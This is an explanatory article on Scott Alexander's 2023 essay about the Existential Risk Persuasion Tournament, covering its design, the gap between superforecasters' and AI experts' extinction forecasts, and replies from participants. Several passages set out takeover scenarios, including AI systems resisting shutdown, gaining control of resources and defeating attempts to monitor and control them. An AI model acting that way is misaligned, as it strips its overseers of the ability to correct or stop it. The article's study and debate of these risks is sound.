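# Scott Alexander's "The Extinction Tournament": superforecasters, experts and the risk of extinction from AI

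## The 2022 tournament and what it found

"The Extinction Tournament" is an essay that the American psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander published in July 2023 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. It is about the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a study in which 169 people forecast and debated the chance that nuclear war, engineered diseases, artificial intelligence or anything else would wipe out humanity. The study ran from June to October 2022. The participants with the best forecasting records put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at well under 1%. Specialists in AI put it about eight times higher, and most of that gap remained after months of debate. Alexander, whose own estimate was 33%, asked whether he had to change his mind because of the result.

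### Superforecasters and experts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, ran the tournament. Tetlock had earlier helped to create the Good Judgment Project, which began as an entrant in a forecasting competition organised by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as the result of a foreign election, and the organisers later compared those probabilities with what happened. Such forecasts are usually graded by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. FRI's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* uses "superforecasters" to mean seasoned forecasters with a record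 of accuracy on the Good Judgment Project's shorter-run questions.

That record covers forecasts up to about two years ahead, and it is little evidence of how well forecasters judge very rare events. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and practically zero. It would therefore take an enormous number of such questions to tell which of them had better judgement. Human extinction is only one question, and if it happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

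In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, an economist and FRI's research director, explained why the tournament included superforecasters. Before the XPT, the best-known estimates came from one philosopher, Toby Ord, who put the chance of existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey covering all the main risks at once. Experts know the latest work in a fast-moving field, but they may be biased towards thinking their own subject dangerous. Superforecasters have shown that they can put sensible numbers on uncertain events, though they have not shown this for events like these.

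The pairing of specialists with superforecasters reflects an old distinction in the study of forecasting between the inside view and the outside view. Forecasters who take the inside view weigh the arguments about the case itself, such as whether an AI system might acquire dangerous goals and what it could do with them. Those who take the outside view ask how similar cases have usually turned out, including past predictions of technological disaster and past disputes between experts and sceptical outsiders. Roughly speaking, specialists bring more to the inside view and superforecasters more to the outside view.

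FRI recruited its experts from academic laboratories, industry and think tanks, and through its professional networks. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third settled their disagreements, according to a passage of the working paper that a reader quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). Karger calls the result a convenience sample, and the experts in it leaned towards effective altruism, a movement in which concern about extinction is common. Of the experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Selection could also have worked the other way. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy to take part, while three superforecasters told him they were declining because they thought the experts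 were wrong.

The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar's post on the AI results, written with FRI, evidently swaps the two totals, since it counts 80 superforecasters but its table shows 88 answering the questions on AI. Among the experts, 30 AI specialists answered the question on AI catastrophe and 29 answered the one on AI extinction. Only about ten of the experts were nuclear specialists.

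### Four stages

All participants had to forecast the main existential risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on topics such as spending on AI training, and could answer more. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, gives an outsider's account of the order of events, which matches Karger's.

1. Participants forecast alone, before seeing anybody else's numbers.
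2. They joined online teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from every field, then discussed the questions and could revise.
3. FRI merged each superforecaster team with an expert team. The mixed teams debated, and each member again submitted an individual forecast.
4. The teams saw the forecasts and arguments of other teams, and members could revise a last time.

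At every stage FRI asked participants for written reasons as well as numbers, and Karger estimated that they wrote more than five million words. They worked in writing on an online platform. Nobody had to join a call, and no moderator directed any two participants to the point on which they disagreed.

### What the money rewarded

FRI rewarded forecasters in three ways. It set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for people whose forecasts for those dates proved accurate. These bonuses used a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters can expect to earn the most by reporting what they really believe. FRI also gave cash prizes for persuasive work, with teammates voting on whose comments and explanations had helped most. For the distant dates, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

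A bonus payable in 2100 motivates no one, so the XPT rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers about long-run risks. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had proposed adding such "intersubjective" measures to the ordinary measures of accuracy. On a long-run risk, each participant gave a personal probability and predicted both the superforecasters' answer and the experts' answer, but only the two predictions earned money.

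A forecaster might believe that AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction by 2100 but expect the others to say 1%. That forecaster should enter 20% as the personal probability and 1% in both boxes for predicting other people's answers. If the superforecasters' median is then 0.38%, the guess of 1% earns far more than a guess of 20% would have. The personal probability does not affect the payment, so the forecaster has no financial reason to move it towards the others' answers, but also gets no direct reward for its accuracy. FRI's headline medians for 2100 are medians of these unpaid personal probabilities. Hadshar describes the long-run forecasts as incentivised, which is true only of the predictions about other people.

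Predicting other people's opinions is supposed to lead forecasters towards the truth because, if those people are careful and well informed, working out the answer carefully is a good way to predict them. Karger acknowledges that everything depends on the choice of group. Someone asked to predict a random New York passer-by's opinion on a complex topic might as well say 50%. He and his collaborators tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions with known answers. A third simply gave their opinion, a third earned money for accuracy, and a third earned money for predicting superforecasters. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the first. This is decent evidence for short-run questions, but it does not cover the forecaster at 20%, who thinks the reference group is mistaken and earns money by predicting its mistake.

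### The forecasts

The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For AI in particular, Hadshar reports these medians, where "experts" means specialists in AI:

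| Risk from AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | Experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

(Karger at one point in the interview gives 6% and 1% as the figures for AI extinction. Those are the final medians for extinction from all causes.)

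Both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes at about 0.004%. This agreement is evidence against the idea that experts exaggerate every danger, or that people who study extinction risks can't handle small probabilities. The historical record provides a base rate for natural causes but not for AI, where the two groups' estimates were furthest apart in percentage points.

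They differed much less about the technology. The experts' median forecast for when an AI system would have a long list of capabilities was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. They disagreed more about what would follow. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave between 2% and 3%. Karger sees this as a clue to why they disagreed about risk, since superforecasters expected capable systems but thought society would absorb them gradually and under regulation.

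A survey after the tournament makes it possible to separate doubt about timing from doubt about danger. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI able to substitute fully for human labour or an equally profound transformation, had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters thought this only 13% likely. On that assumption, their median forecast for human extinction by 2100 was 1%. The same respondents' median for AI extinction without the assumption was 0.225%, so Hadshar writes that they more than quadrupled their forecast. The experts went from 2% to 6%. The comparison is inexact because the survey question did not name a cause of extinction, and the superforecasters' tournament figure for all causes was already 1%. Either way, slow timelines cannot be the main reason for the superforecasters' low numbers, since most of them thought humanity would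 very probably survive even if AGI arrived.

The teams' written summaries give some idea of why. Participants with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be very hard logistically, that millions of people live in remote places an AI would have little reason to reach, that humans would defend themselves, and that governments would keep AI systems away from critical functions. Those with high estimates pointed to engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and technologies not yet invented. They also argued that AI systems might resist being shut down, that there is commercial pressure to hand over control to them because it is efficient, and that an AI might need to succeed only once. Few of these points can be checked quickly against facts, which may be part of why they changed so few minds.

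Despite the low estimates, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks.

FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the medians of the tournament's superforecasters and experts. The researchers then showed the same people a few known small probabilities, such as the chance of dying by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million. Some respondents seem to have just picked the smallest number offered, and superforecasters are surely more used to small probabilities than the public is. But FRI had not tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts, so the format of the question may have inflated their answers too.

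### Persuasion and intersubjective accuracy

Despite the tournament's name, there was little persuasion. Between the first stage and the last, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, while the ratio fell from twelve to about eight. Karger reports that the change is statistically significant by a conventional test but advises against relying on it, because teammates' forecasts are not independent and news about AI safety may have changed people's views during those months. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which may have hidden some changes in opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in its announcement that few minds had changed, even among the most active participants. People later disputed whether those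 participants had engaged seriously with each other.

Participants with high intersubjective accuracy, those who best predicted what others would say, gave lower estimates of every risk, which seemed to favour the sceptics. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for AI experts as a whole.

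This is weak evidence that the low estimates are true. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters scored higher on the measure because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who belong to a small community that has spent years discussing forecasts together. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts. More basically, people tend to assume that others think somewhat as they do, so participants whose own views are close to the typical view can guess it more easily. The typical view in this tournament was that extinction is unlikely, but if most participants had been alarmed, the same measure might well have favoured those who were.

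The journal version of the study, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, keeps the main findings: the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, above all about AI, and neither group persuaded the other much. Its abstract doesn't give medians; the ones Alexander saw came from the July 2023 working paper. Karger and colleagues add that the stalemate is puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of their views on questions where embarrassing feedback was far off. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

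The second observation suggests that these participants misread their colleagues, but the first is harder to interpret, because someone who correctly foresaw a danger several decades away would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Karger had made much the same point in the interview, saying that near the start of a curve, a forecaster who expects it to stay flat and one who expects it to explode will predict similar things for the next two years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later reported no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so the results did not distinguish the two kinds of forecaster either.

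## Alexander's essay of July 2023

When Alexander disagrees with experts, his excuse is usually that they have bad incentives or that they don't understand statistics and prediction very well. Neither excuse seemed to apply to the XPT. FRI had paid for good forecasts, and about half the participants were superforecasters, whom it would be odd to accuse of misunderstanding probability. "This study could have been deliberately designed to make me sweat," he wrote. He thought there was a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction, and he summarised the tournament's forecasts as 0.3–5%. His figure was eleven times the AI specialists' median and nearly ninety times the superforecasters'.

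Alexander asked whether anyone could look at a poll of the world's top experts and the most successful forecasters, correctly rewarded and combined, and say "yeah, okay, but I disagree". That description makes the study sound stronger than it was, since its AI specialists were a convenience sample of about 30. The essay's opening, which is reproduced in Prophet's audio version, *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), describes getting the two groups "in the same room" and offering prizes for accurate answers. The groups debated online and in writing, however, and no prize depended on the accuracy of a forecast for 2100. Alexander also wrote that no amount of discussion could change minds on either side, although the AI experts' median forecast for extinction had halved.

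### Questions with a historical record

Alexander had few objections to the forecasts that could draw on history. He estimated from past centuries that a natural plague severe enough to count had about a 25% chance of occurring in any hundred years. At a constant rate, this gives 1 − 0.75^0.78, or about 20%, for the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. Medicine has improved, so the true figure should be lower. The experts gave 8% and the superforecasters 4%, and he thought both were reasonable given the record. Both groups mostly extended the past rate when forecasting how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency.

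(A participant later pointed out that the pathogen questions required the deaths of only 1% of humanity. The plague figures are therefore not comparable with the forecasts of an AI catastrophe, which had to kill 10%.)

Zvi Mowshowitz disputes even this part of the essay in *AI #21* (2023), an issue of his weekly AI newsletter. He argues that the population is far larger than in most of the centuries that supply the base rate, that living conditions are changing much faster, and that modern medicine did less against Covid-19 than one might have hoped. Over the rest of the century, AI could also transform medicine, or kill everyone, which would rule out a later plague. He thinks a smooth extrapolation to 2100 already assumes that AI won't matter much.

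That seems right, and it limits what we can learn about the AI forecasts from the plague forecasts. People who extend trends will do well on most questions and badly on those where the trend breaks. Global catastrophes also don't offer much of a trend to extend. Alexander noted that Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about 20% of humanity, but over decades, whereas the XPT allowed five years. (One reader replied that the Black Death swept western Eurasia between 1346 and 1353, which is closer to five years.) On questions without good data, the superforecasters were consistently more sceptical than the experts. This could be good judgement or just habit, and their answers about plagues don't help us tell which.

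### Money, effort and arguments

Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't work for extinction, because nobody can collect if it happens. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*, and that in 2100 the organisers will pay a bonus equal to 1 minus the Brier score. The bonus is 1 − *q*² if humanity survives and worthless if it doesn't. The expected reward is therefore (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*²), which is highest at *q* = 0 whatever the value of *p*, so even someone who thought extinction 90% likely would do best by reporting zero.

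FRI avoided this problem with reciprocal scoring, but Alexander's phrase "correctly incentivized" is only half right, because nobody earned anything for working hard on a personal probability. Prize money also doesn't remove the incentives people already have. Specialists in extinction have some professional interest in extinction being likely, and people with a reputation for sober forecasting may not want to sound like cranks.

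Alexander also doubted that the participants had engaged with the subject. He wrote that many of them "hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction before", and that some of the AI experts might have been people who make robot arms. He thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little for even a smart person to absorb the topic. If anything, he understated the distraction, since FRI had 45 shorter-run questions on top of the main ones.

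But if unfamiliarity had kept the estimates down, hearing the arguments should have raised them, and both groups' medians fell. This is evidence against Alexander's explanation, though not decisive, because many experts dropped out. The explanation also fits the superforecasters much better than the experts, since few superforecasters had links to effective altruism, while many experts did and could hardly have avoided the topic there.

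Mowshowitz went further than Alexander and concluded that the tournament had failed to produce serious thinking about existential risk, and that its results should therefore change people's probabilities "essentially not at all". He also reported that one participant remembered good, serious discussion that hadn't changed anyone's mind. If that experience was typical, the continued disagreement is harder to dismiss.

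Alexander is most critical of the sceptics' reasons. He drew on an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey's opponents had suggested that AI might be all hype or might never understand causality. Alexander thought he could respect a number alone from a good forecaster, but found it harder to take the forecaster seriously after hearing "the same dumb arguments" that he rolled his eyes at elsewhere.

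Alexander's reasoning was somewhat circular, because he used his own judgement of the arguments to discount a tournament that was supposed to be evidence about whether that judgement was reliable. Anyone who disagrees with experts can do the same, since they generally think the experts' arguments are bad. This circularity can be avoided where an argument depends on a checkable fact, as the one about causality partly does. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed methods for calculating the effect of an action, which McCluskey's sceptical opponent apparently hadn't taken into account. However, a person generally has to supply those methods with a diagram of what causes what. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that learning the diagram from raw data was still an unsolved problem in 2023, so the sceptic may have been ill-informed but not foolish.

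Alexander was also judging the sceptics second-hand and by some of their weaker arguments. Their written summaries contained a better one, that killing every person on Earth would be very hard. Someone who found the remarks about hype and causality silly would still need to answer that argument.

### Forecasts that already looked wrong

Participants made their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Alexander wondered whether they would have answered differently after seeing it, and he found one forecast that was already out of date. FRI had asked participants to predict the cost of the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $65 million. By July 2023, according to a leak, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-4, had cost $63 million to train.

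The question was about a maximum, so the answer could not fall in the remaining seventeen months. If the leak was accurate, the answer was already at least $63 million, 80% above the superforecasters' median. The experts' median would also be too low if any company spent more than $65 million on a run before the deadline.

This is better evidence than it may look, because superforecasters are supposed to be good at forecasting two years ahead. Spending also affects how soon powerful AI is likely to arrive. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's answers with the assumptions in a model built by Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. With Epoch's default assumptions, which extend past trends, the model's median date for transformative AI is 2036. Lower expected spending on training implies a later date.

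Still, Alexander picked this question out of dozens after the answer was known. The answer suggests that the superforecasters underestimated the pace of investment by nearly half, but it doesn't suggest that they underestimated the chance of extinction by a factor of about ninety, as they would have if his 33% were right.

His other example was a question on when an AI would pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He gave the medians as 2060 for superforecasters and 2045 for experts, and thought GPT-4 was so close that some system would probably pass by the 2030s. This seems to be the question for which Hadshar reports medians of 2060 and 2046. If so, a system needed a long list of abilities to pass, and a convincing conversation would not have been enough. GPT-4 made both dates look late, especially the superforecasters', but Alexander was comparing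 them with his own new forecast, and no forecast had yet been proved wrong.

### The comparison with Metaculus

Alexander used Metaculus to estimate how much ChatGPT and GPT-4 might have changed the tournament's results. Metaculus is a website where anyone can post probability forecasts and revise them at any time, so its forecasts showed how opinion had moved since the tournament.

| Probability of catastrophe by 2100 | Metaculus, summer 2022 | Metaculus, July 2023 | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Alexander's adjusted figure |
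|---|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 30% | 38% | 9% | 11% |
| From AI | 6% | 15% | 2.13% | 5% |

He got the last column by multiplying the superforecasters' figures by the same factors. The Metaculus estimate for AI had risen by a factor of 2.5, and 2.5 times 2.13% is about 5%. The method assumes that superforecasters would have reacted to the news as Metaculus users did. But the two groups' estimates had started far apart, and Alexander suggested this might be because Metaculus is popular with people who already worry about existential risk. Such people may also react more strongly to impressive new systems.

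Even if the assumption holds, the adjustment does little to support his estimate. Applying the same factor to the superforecasters' figure for extinction raises it from 0.38% to 0.95%. After GPT-4, the Metaculus users gave AI a 15% chance of causing a *catastrophe*, less than half the chance Alexander gave it of causing extinction, a much more extreme outcome.

He then raised a difficulty for his own argument. Since 2022, people had mainly learned that AI might arrive sooner, but most participants already expected AGI by 2100. The superforecasters' median probability was 75% and the experts' was about 87%. If the superforecasters became certain that AGI would arrive by then but kept their opinion of how dangerous it would be, their estimate for extinction from AI would rise by at most a third, from 0.38% to about 0.5%. For it to rise further, they would have to conclude that AI is more dangerous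 than they had thought, perhaps because an earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare.

Mowshowitz thought Alexander had missed what was strange about the 75%. He thought that people who expected machines as capable as humans, but also expected the world to carry on much as before, had not understood what they were predicting, so he felt safe ignoring their estimates of risk. He called what they were predicting "a sterile AGI". The superforecasters' low forecasts for economic growth support his view.

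But some of the problem may lie in the word "AGI". FRI asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI existed, or, if he could not answer, whether a panel of five people who knew his work well would. The later survey used a more demanding definition, and superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. Their 75% on the Bostrom question was for a date thirty years later, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many of them had something less dramatic in mind when they answered that question.

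A reader made a similar objection to using Metaculus as a guide to what superforecasters believed about superintelligence. The term usually means a mind far beyond the most gifted humans, but the reader noted that the Metaculus definition included systems that merely matched human abilities. Superforecasters could therefore accept the roughly 50% chance by 2100 that one might infer from the site and still think anything much smarter was unlikely. If they did see a 50% chance of superintelligence in the usual sense, their 0.38% for extinction would mean they thought humanity had a better than 99% chance of surviving it, which would be remarkably confident.

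### The passenger and the pilots

None of these doubts is strong enough to justify ignoring the tournament. Alexander ended by asking what a person in his position should do. He used the familiar cartoon of an airline passenger who thinks he should be flying the plane instead of the pilots. The passenger is ridiculous, and so is someone who denies the moon landings, but both presumably feel they have good reasons.

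In what Alexander called the inside-view theory of updating, you consult a "mysterious lobe of your brain" and accept its answer, so you lower your estimate of the risk only if the tournament has made you less worried. On the outside view, you are one more person who disagrees with the experts, and you consider how often such people turn out to be right. Your intuition can't settle the question on this view, because people who deny the moon landing have intuitions too.

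The comparison with pilots makes deference look easier than it is. Airlines complete tens of millions of flights a year and only a few end in disaster. Pilots learn within seconds of each landing whether the approach was any good. Nobody gets such feedback about human extinction. Superforecasters have had it on questions that resolve within a couple of years, and AI researchers on whether their systems work, but we can infer little from either record about their skill at predicting extinction. Professional stock-pickers might be a closer comparison, since they know far more about companies than most of us do and mostly fail to beat the market.

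Alexander would also have to choose which group to defer to, since the AI specialists put the risk of extinction from AI at 3% and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

The lack of feedback also counts against Alexander's own estimate. He had no record of predicting extinctions, and his 33% came from the same kind of reasoning about an unprecedented event. If the cartoon fails, everybody's number deserves less confidence, but that is no reason to trust his more than theirs. The experts and superforecasters disagreed about how low the figure should be, but both groups put it well below his, which is perhaps weak evidence for a lower figure.

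### Acting on one number and publishing another

Alexander considered a compromise in which people generally act on the outside view, "in order to be a good citizen", but keep their inside-view estimate intact so that others don't count the same opinions twice.

Suppose Ann and Bob have each studied a risk independently and put it at 2%, while Carl puts it at 32%. The average is 12%, and Carl, being modest, announces that as his own opinion. A newcomer then averages the three public figures, 2%, 2% and 12%, and gets 5.3%. This counts Ann's and Bob's estimates twice, once directly and once through Carl, and gives Carl's original judgement only a ninth of the weight instead of a third. If Carl then follows the average down to 5.3%, the next newcomer will find Ann and Bob at 2% and Carl and the first newcomer at 5.3%, which average 3.7%. The apparent consensus has dropped from 12% to 3.7% even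 though nobody has learned anything new about the risk.

Under Alexander's compromise, Carl would keep telling people 32% but act as if the answer were 12%. The newcomer would then average 2%, 2% and 32% and get the right answer, 12%.

This works only if people say which kind of number they are giving. A reader who sees "33%" on a blog can't tell whether it is the author's raw judgement or an estimate adjusted for everyone else's views. People also infer beliefs from actions, so those who watch Carl spend his money as if the risk were 12% may conclude that this is what he believes.

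The XPT has the same problem, because participants saw one another's forecasts before submitting their final ones, so the published medians may already include some deference. Someone who wanted to avoid double-counting might prefer the first-stage medians for AI extinction, 6% and 0.5%, though these leave out whatever the participants learned from each other.

Alexander lowered his estimate, by an amount that one reader thought about right and another thought much too small. It is hard to say which reader was correct, because even someone who gives the experts as much weight as himself has to choose how to combine the numbers. The ordinary average of Alexander's earlier 33% and the AI specialists' 3% is 18%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives small probabilities more influence and yields 11%. With the superforecasters' 0.38% instead of the specialists' 3%,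 the two methods give about 17% and 4%. Someone could therefore agree with Alexander about whom to trust, and how much, and still reach an estimate a quarter as high as his.

Alexander still finds the problem hard in *My AI Opinions* (2026). He writes that he knows he is ignorant about the technical work on making AI safe, but can't use the outside view to correct for this because most specialists in that work disagree with most other AI experts and common sense, and he gives the two sides about equal weight.

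## Replies from participants, readers and the organisers, 2023–2024

### What taking part was like

Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster whose account Alexander had used, blamed much of the stalemate on the tournament's design. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few underlying disputes, such as when AGI would become dangerous if its goals differed from ours, and how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but he thought the discussion achieved little after the first couple of weeks.

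He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many of his fellow superforecasters suspected that recent progress was more hype. He found this understandable, because anyone who followed AI through the headlines would have seen 75 years of overstatement, and he was asking them to believe that the industry had switched to understatement. He also lacked solid evidence for his own impression that AI had gone from replacing under 1% of human thinking to about 10% within a decade. He was unsure how much the superforecasters' scepticism should change his view, since neither group seemed to know much that he didn't.

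About a dozen other participants described their experiences under Alexander's essay. Their accounts are unchecked anecdotes from people who happened to read the blog. One had found the tournament through the blog, thought hard about the first round, and withdrew after nobody on the team started a discussion. A software engineer who had also applied through the blog couldn't see why FRI would count them as a specialist in existential risk. Another believed FRI had classed them as a superforecaster, which they said they were not, and remembered a teammate who thought humanity could die out only if God decided it. In one team, only about a fifth kept talking after the first round. Another participant recalled people who thought an event more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050.

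Other participants had a better experience. One remembered that several teammates wrote detailed, well-supported explanations and that there was a lot of discussion of how AI might cause extinction, but that none of it changed people's minds. Another thought the best discussions came in the later stages, which those who left early missed.

A few absurd answers would hardly matter, because a median doesn't depend on how extreme the outliers are. Widespread lack of effort would matter more. A biology specialist admitted going along with everyone else on the AI questions. That forecast would not have affected the AI specialists' median of 3%, but superforecasters who did the same would have made their group appear to agree more than it did.

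Each side also thought the other was ignorant. A sceptical participant thought that most of the worried camp had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and hadn't dealt with technical critics of the case for doom. McCluskey didn't notice machine learning expertise among the superforecasters, but it may have been there, since one who replied to Alexander had a PhD in the field.

Alexander had wondered whether ChatGPT would have changed the forecasts. Its abilities shocked the software engineer, but they lowered their estimate of extinction from 3% to between 2% and 2.5%, because it showed that a capable AI need not have dangerous goals of its own. A participant who had said 22% during the tournament raised their estimate to somewhere in the thirties.

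### The case for a low number

Several sceptical participants defended their numbers in the comments on the essay. One superforecaster stressed that the XPT counted an event as extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people survived, so an AI would have to hunt down desert nomads, Amazonian tribes, Pacific islanders and billionaires in bunkers. One of the tournament's teams had noted that two million people live in the Sahara alone. This superforecaster still put the risk at about 3%, the same as the AI specialists, but thought the wording ruled out a higher figure.

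The superforecaster with the PhD asked readers to imagine that all the world's governments had agreed to exterminate humanity. They would not have enough nuclear weapons to do it, and a pathogen would need to be about as lethal as Ebola and as infectious as the common cold. An AI would also have to keep its power stations running without the people who maintain them. Society would first have to give AI that much control, and people adopt new technology slowly. Personal computers, for example, took decades to show up in productivity statistics. Rival AI systems might also interfere with one another.

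The difficulty of killing the last few thousand people explains why forecasts of extinction are lower than forecasts of catastrophe, but it explains little of the disagreement between AI specialists and superforecasters. The specialists' median forecast was nearly six times the superforecasters' for an AI catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. Slow adoption is also a better argument against extinction by 2050 than by 2100, since a delay of two or three decades would still leave much of the century.

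The participant to whom McCluskey had recommended Judea Pearl's work on causality also replied, with a list of about twelve things that must all happen:

1. AI reaches human level.
2. It goes on to superintelligence.
3. That superintelligence is general, not confined to particular fields.
4. One system dominates, instead of several that balance each other.
5. Robots and sensors improve enough for AI to act in the physical world.
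6. All this becomes cheap enough and needs little enough power.
7. The necessary infrastructure spreads around the globe.
8. The public accepts the system.
9. Governments and armies accept it.
10. People let it manage the world's resources.
11. Attempts to monitor and control it fail.
12. It can kill everyone before anybody is able to respond.

If each of the twelve steps has a 90% chance, the chance of all twelve is 0.9¹², or about 28%. At 70% each, it is 0.7¹², or about 1.4%. The participant used this to show how modest disagreements about every step could leave people as far apart as the worried camp and the sceptics.

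The obvious reply is that the steps aren't independent. Multiplying works only if each figure is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened, and the remaining steps look much easier once people have handed their economies to a superintelligence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that we live in a world where everything is easy for AI and each step has a 95% chance, and a 50% chance that we live in one where each step has only a 45% chance. Each step taken alone has a 70% chance, but the chance of all twelve is half of 0.95¹² plus half of 0.45¹², or about 27%, rather than the 1.4% given by 0.7¹².

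The participant granted that some steps might be nearly certain, or become more likely once others had happened. The list also describes only one route to disaster. Another reader pointed out that AI weapons might wipe people out in a war between great powers without any system being generally superhuman. A long chain of steps can also produce an estimate that is too high, if someone leaves out a necessary step. Such chains are useful for identifying where people disagree, but the final probability depends heavily on how the author divides the scenario into steps.

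This participant added that an estimate of about 0.5% did not mean that AI is safe. The sceptics thought the risk was high enough to justify spending a lot to reduce it.

### Small probabilities and track records

One reader, who had managed a superforecaster on the Good Judgment Project, recalled that this person often gave a 0% chance to things that could realistically happen. The Brier score does little to discourage this. If ten independent events each have a 10% chance of happening, a forecaster who puts them all at zero has a 35% chance of being right on all ten (the reader said 50%).

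With the tournament's figures the problem is worse. Suppose each of a series of events has a true chance of 3%, and one forecaster says 3% while another says 0.38%. On average, the second forecaster's score is worse by the square of the error, (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007 per question. Luck can easily outweigh a difference that small, because the gap between the two scores on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.009, thirteen times as large. Averaging over *n* independent questions divides this noise by √*n*, so the expected difference reaches two standard errors only after about 680 questions. Over ten questions, the forecaster who says 0.38% will score better 74% of the time, because that is the chance that none of the events happens.

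A logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, would reduce the number of questions needed from 680 to about 390, still far more than anyone could assemble about new technologies that might kill everybody. The superforecasters' record is therefore little evidence of whether 0.38% is a better estimate than 3%. But the AI specialists don't have such a record either, so the objection is no reason to prefer their figure.

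### Selection and framing

Many readers had a simpler explanation for the disagreement, which was that people who worry about a danger are more likely to study it, and their careers then depend on it. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy made the argument more carefully. He thought the experts were more likely to be too pessimistic than the superforecasters were to be too optimistic. Someone who is too pessimistic may well become an expert on catastrophe, and the work won't necessarily correct their pessimism, whereas a superforecaster who is too optimistic in general will keep getting questions wrong. The groups also exchanged arguments before the final forecasts, so the experts had a chance to point out any dangers the superforecasters had missed.

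Clancy also found signs that respondents who worried more about AI were more inclined to worry in general. On a question that seemed to have little to do with AI, the most concerned third of respondents gave a catastrophe a 0.14% chance by 2100, compared with 0.01% among the least concerned third.

This is a good reason to discount the experts somewhat, but the feedback superforecasters get may be less useful than Clancy supposes, since it mostly rewards extending trends that AI might break. The exchange of arguments was also incomplete in at least one field. The biology specialist said that the tournament's rules against sharing dangerous information had made it harder to explain their worries about engineered diseases to superforecasters.

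One reader suspected that the background material had also influenced the experts. The material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%, and the reader thought experts might have been reluctant to stray far from that figure. The participant who had said 22% thought the same material had lowered people's estimates, because they took the estimates of Toby Ord and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to be the extreme position and didn't want to sound crazier. The material could have affected different people in each of these ways, which would make the experts look more united than they were.

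The form of the question may also have affected people's answers. In FRI's survey of the public, the median for existential risk in general fell from 5% when people answered in percentages to about one in 15 million when the question used odds and gave examples of other small risks. The median for AI extinction fell about as sharply. FRI changed the format and the examples together, so the results don't show which had more effect.

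### FRI's first answers

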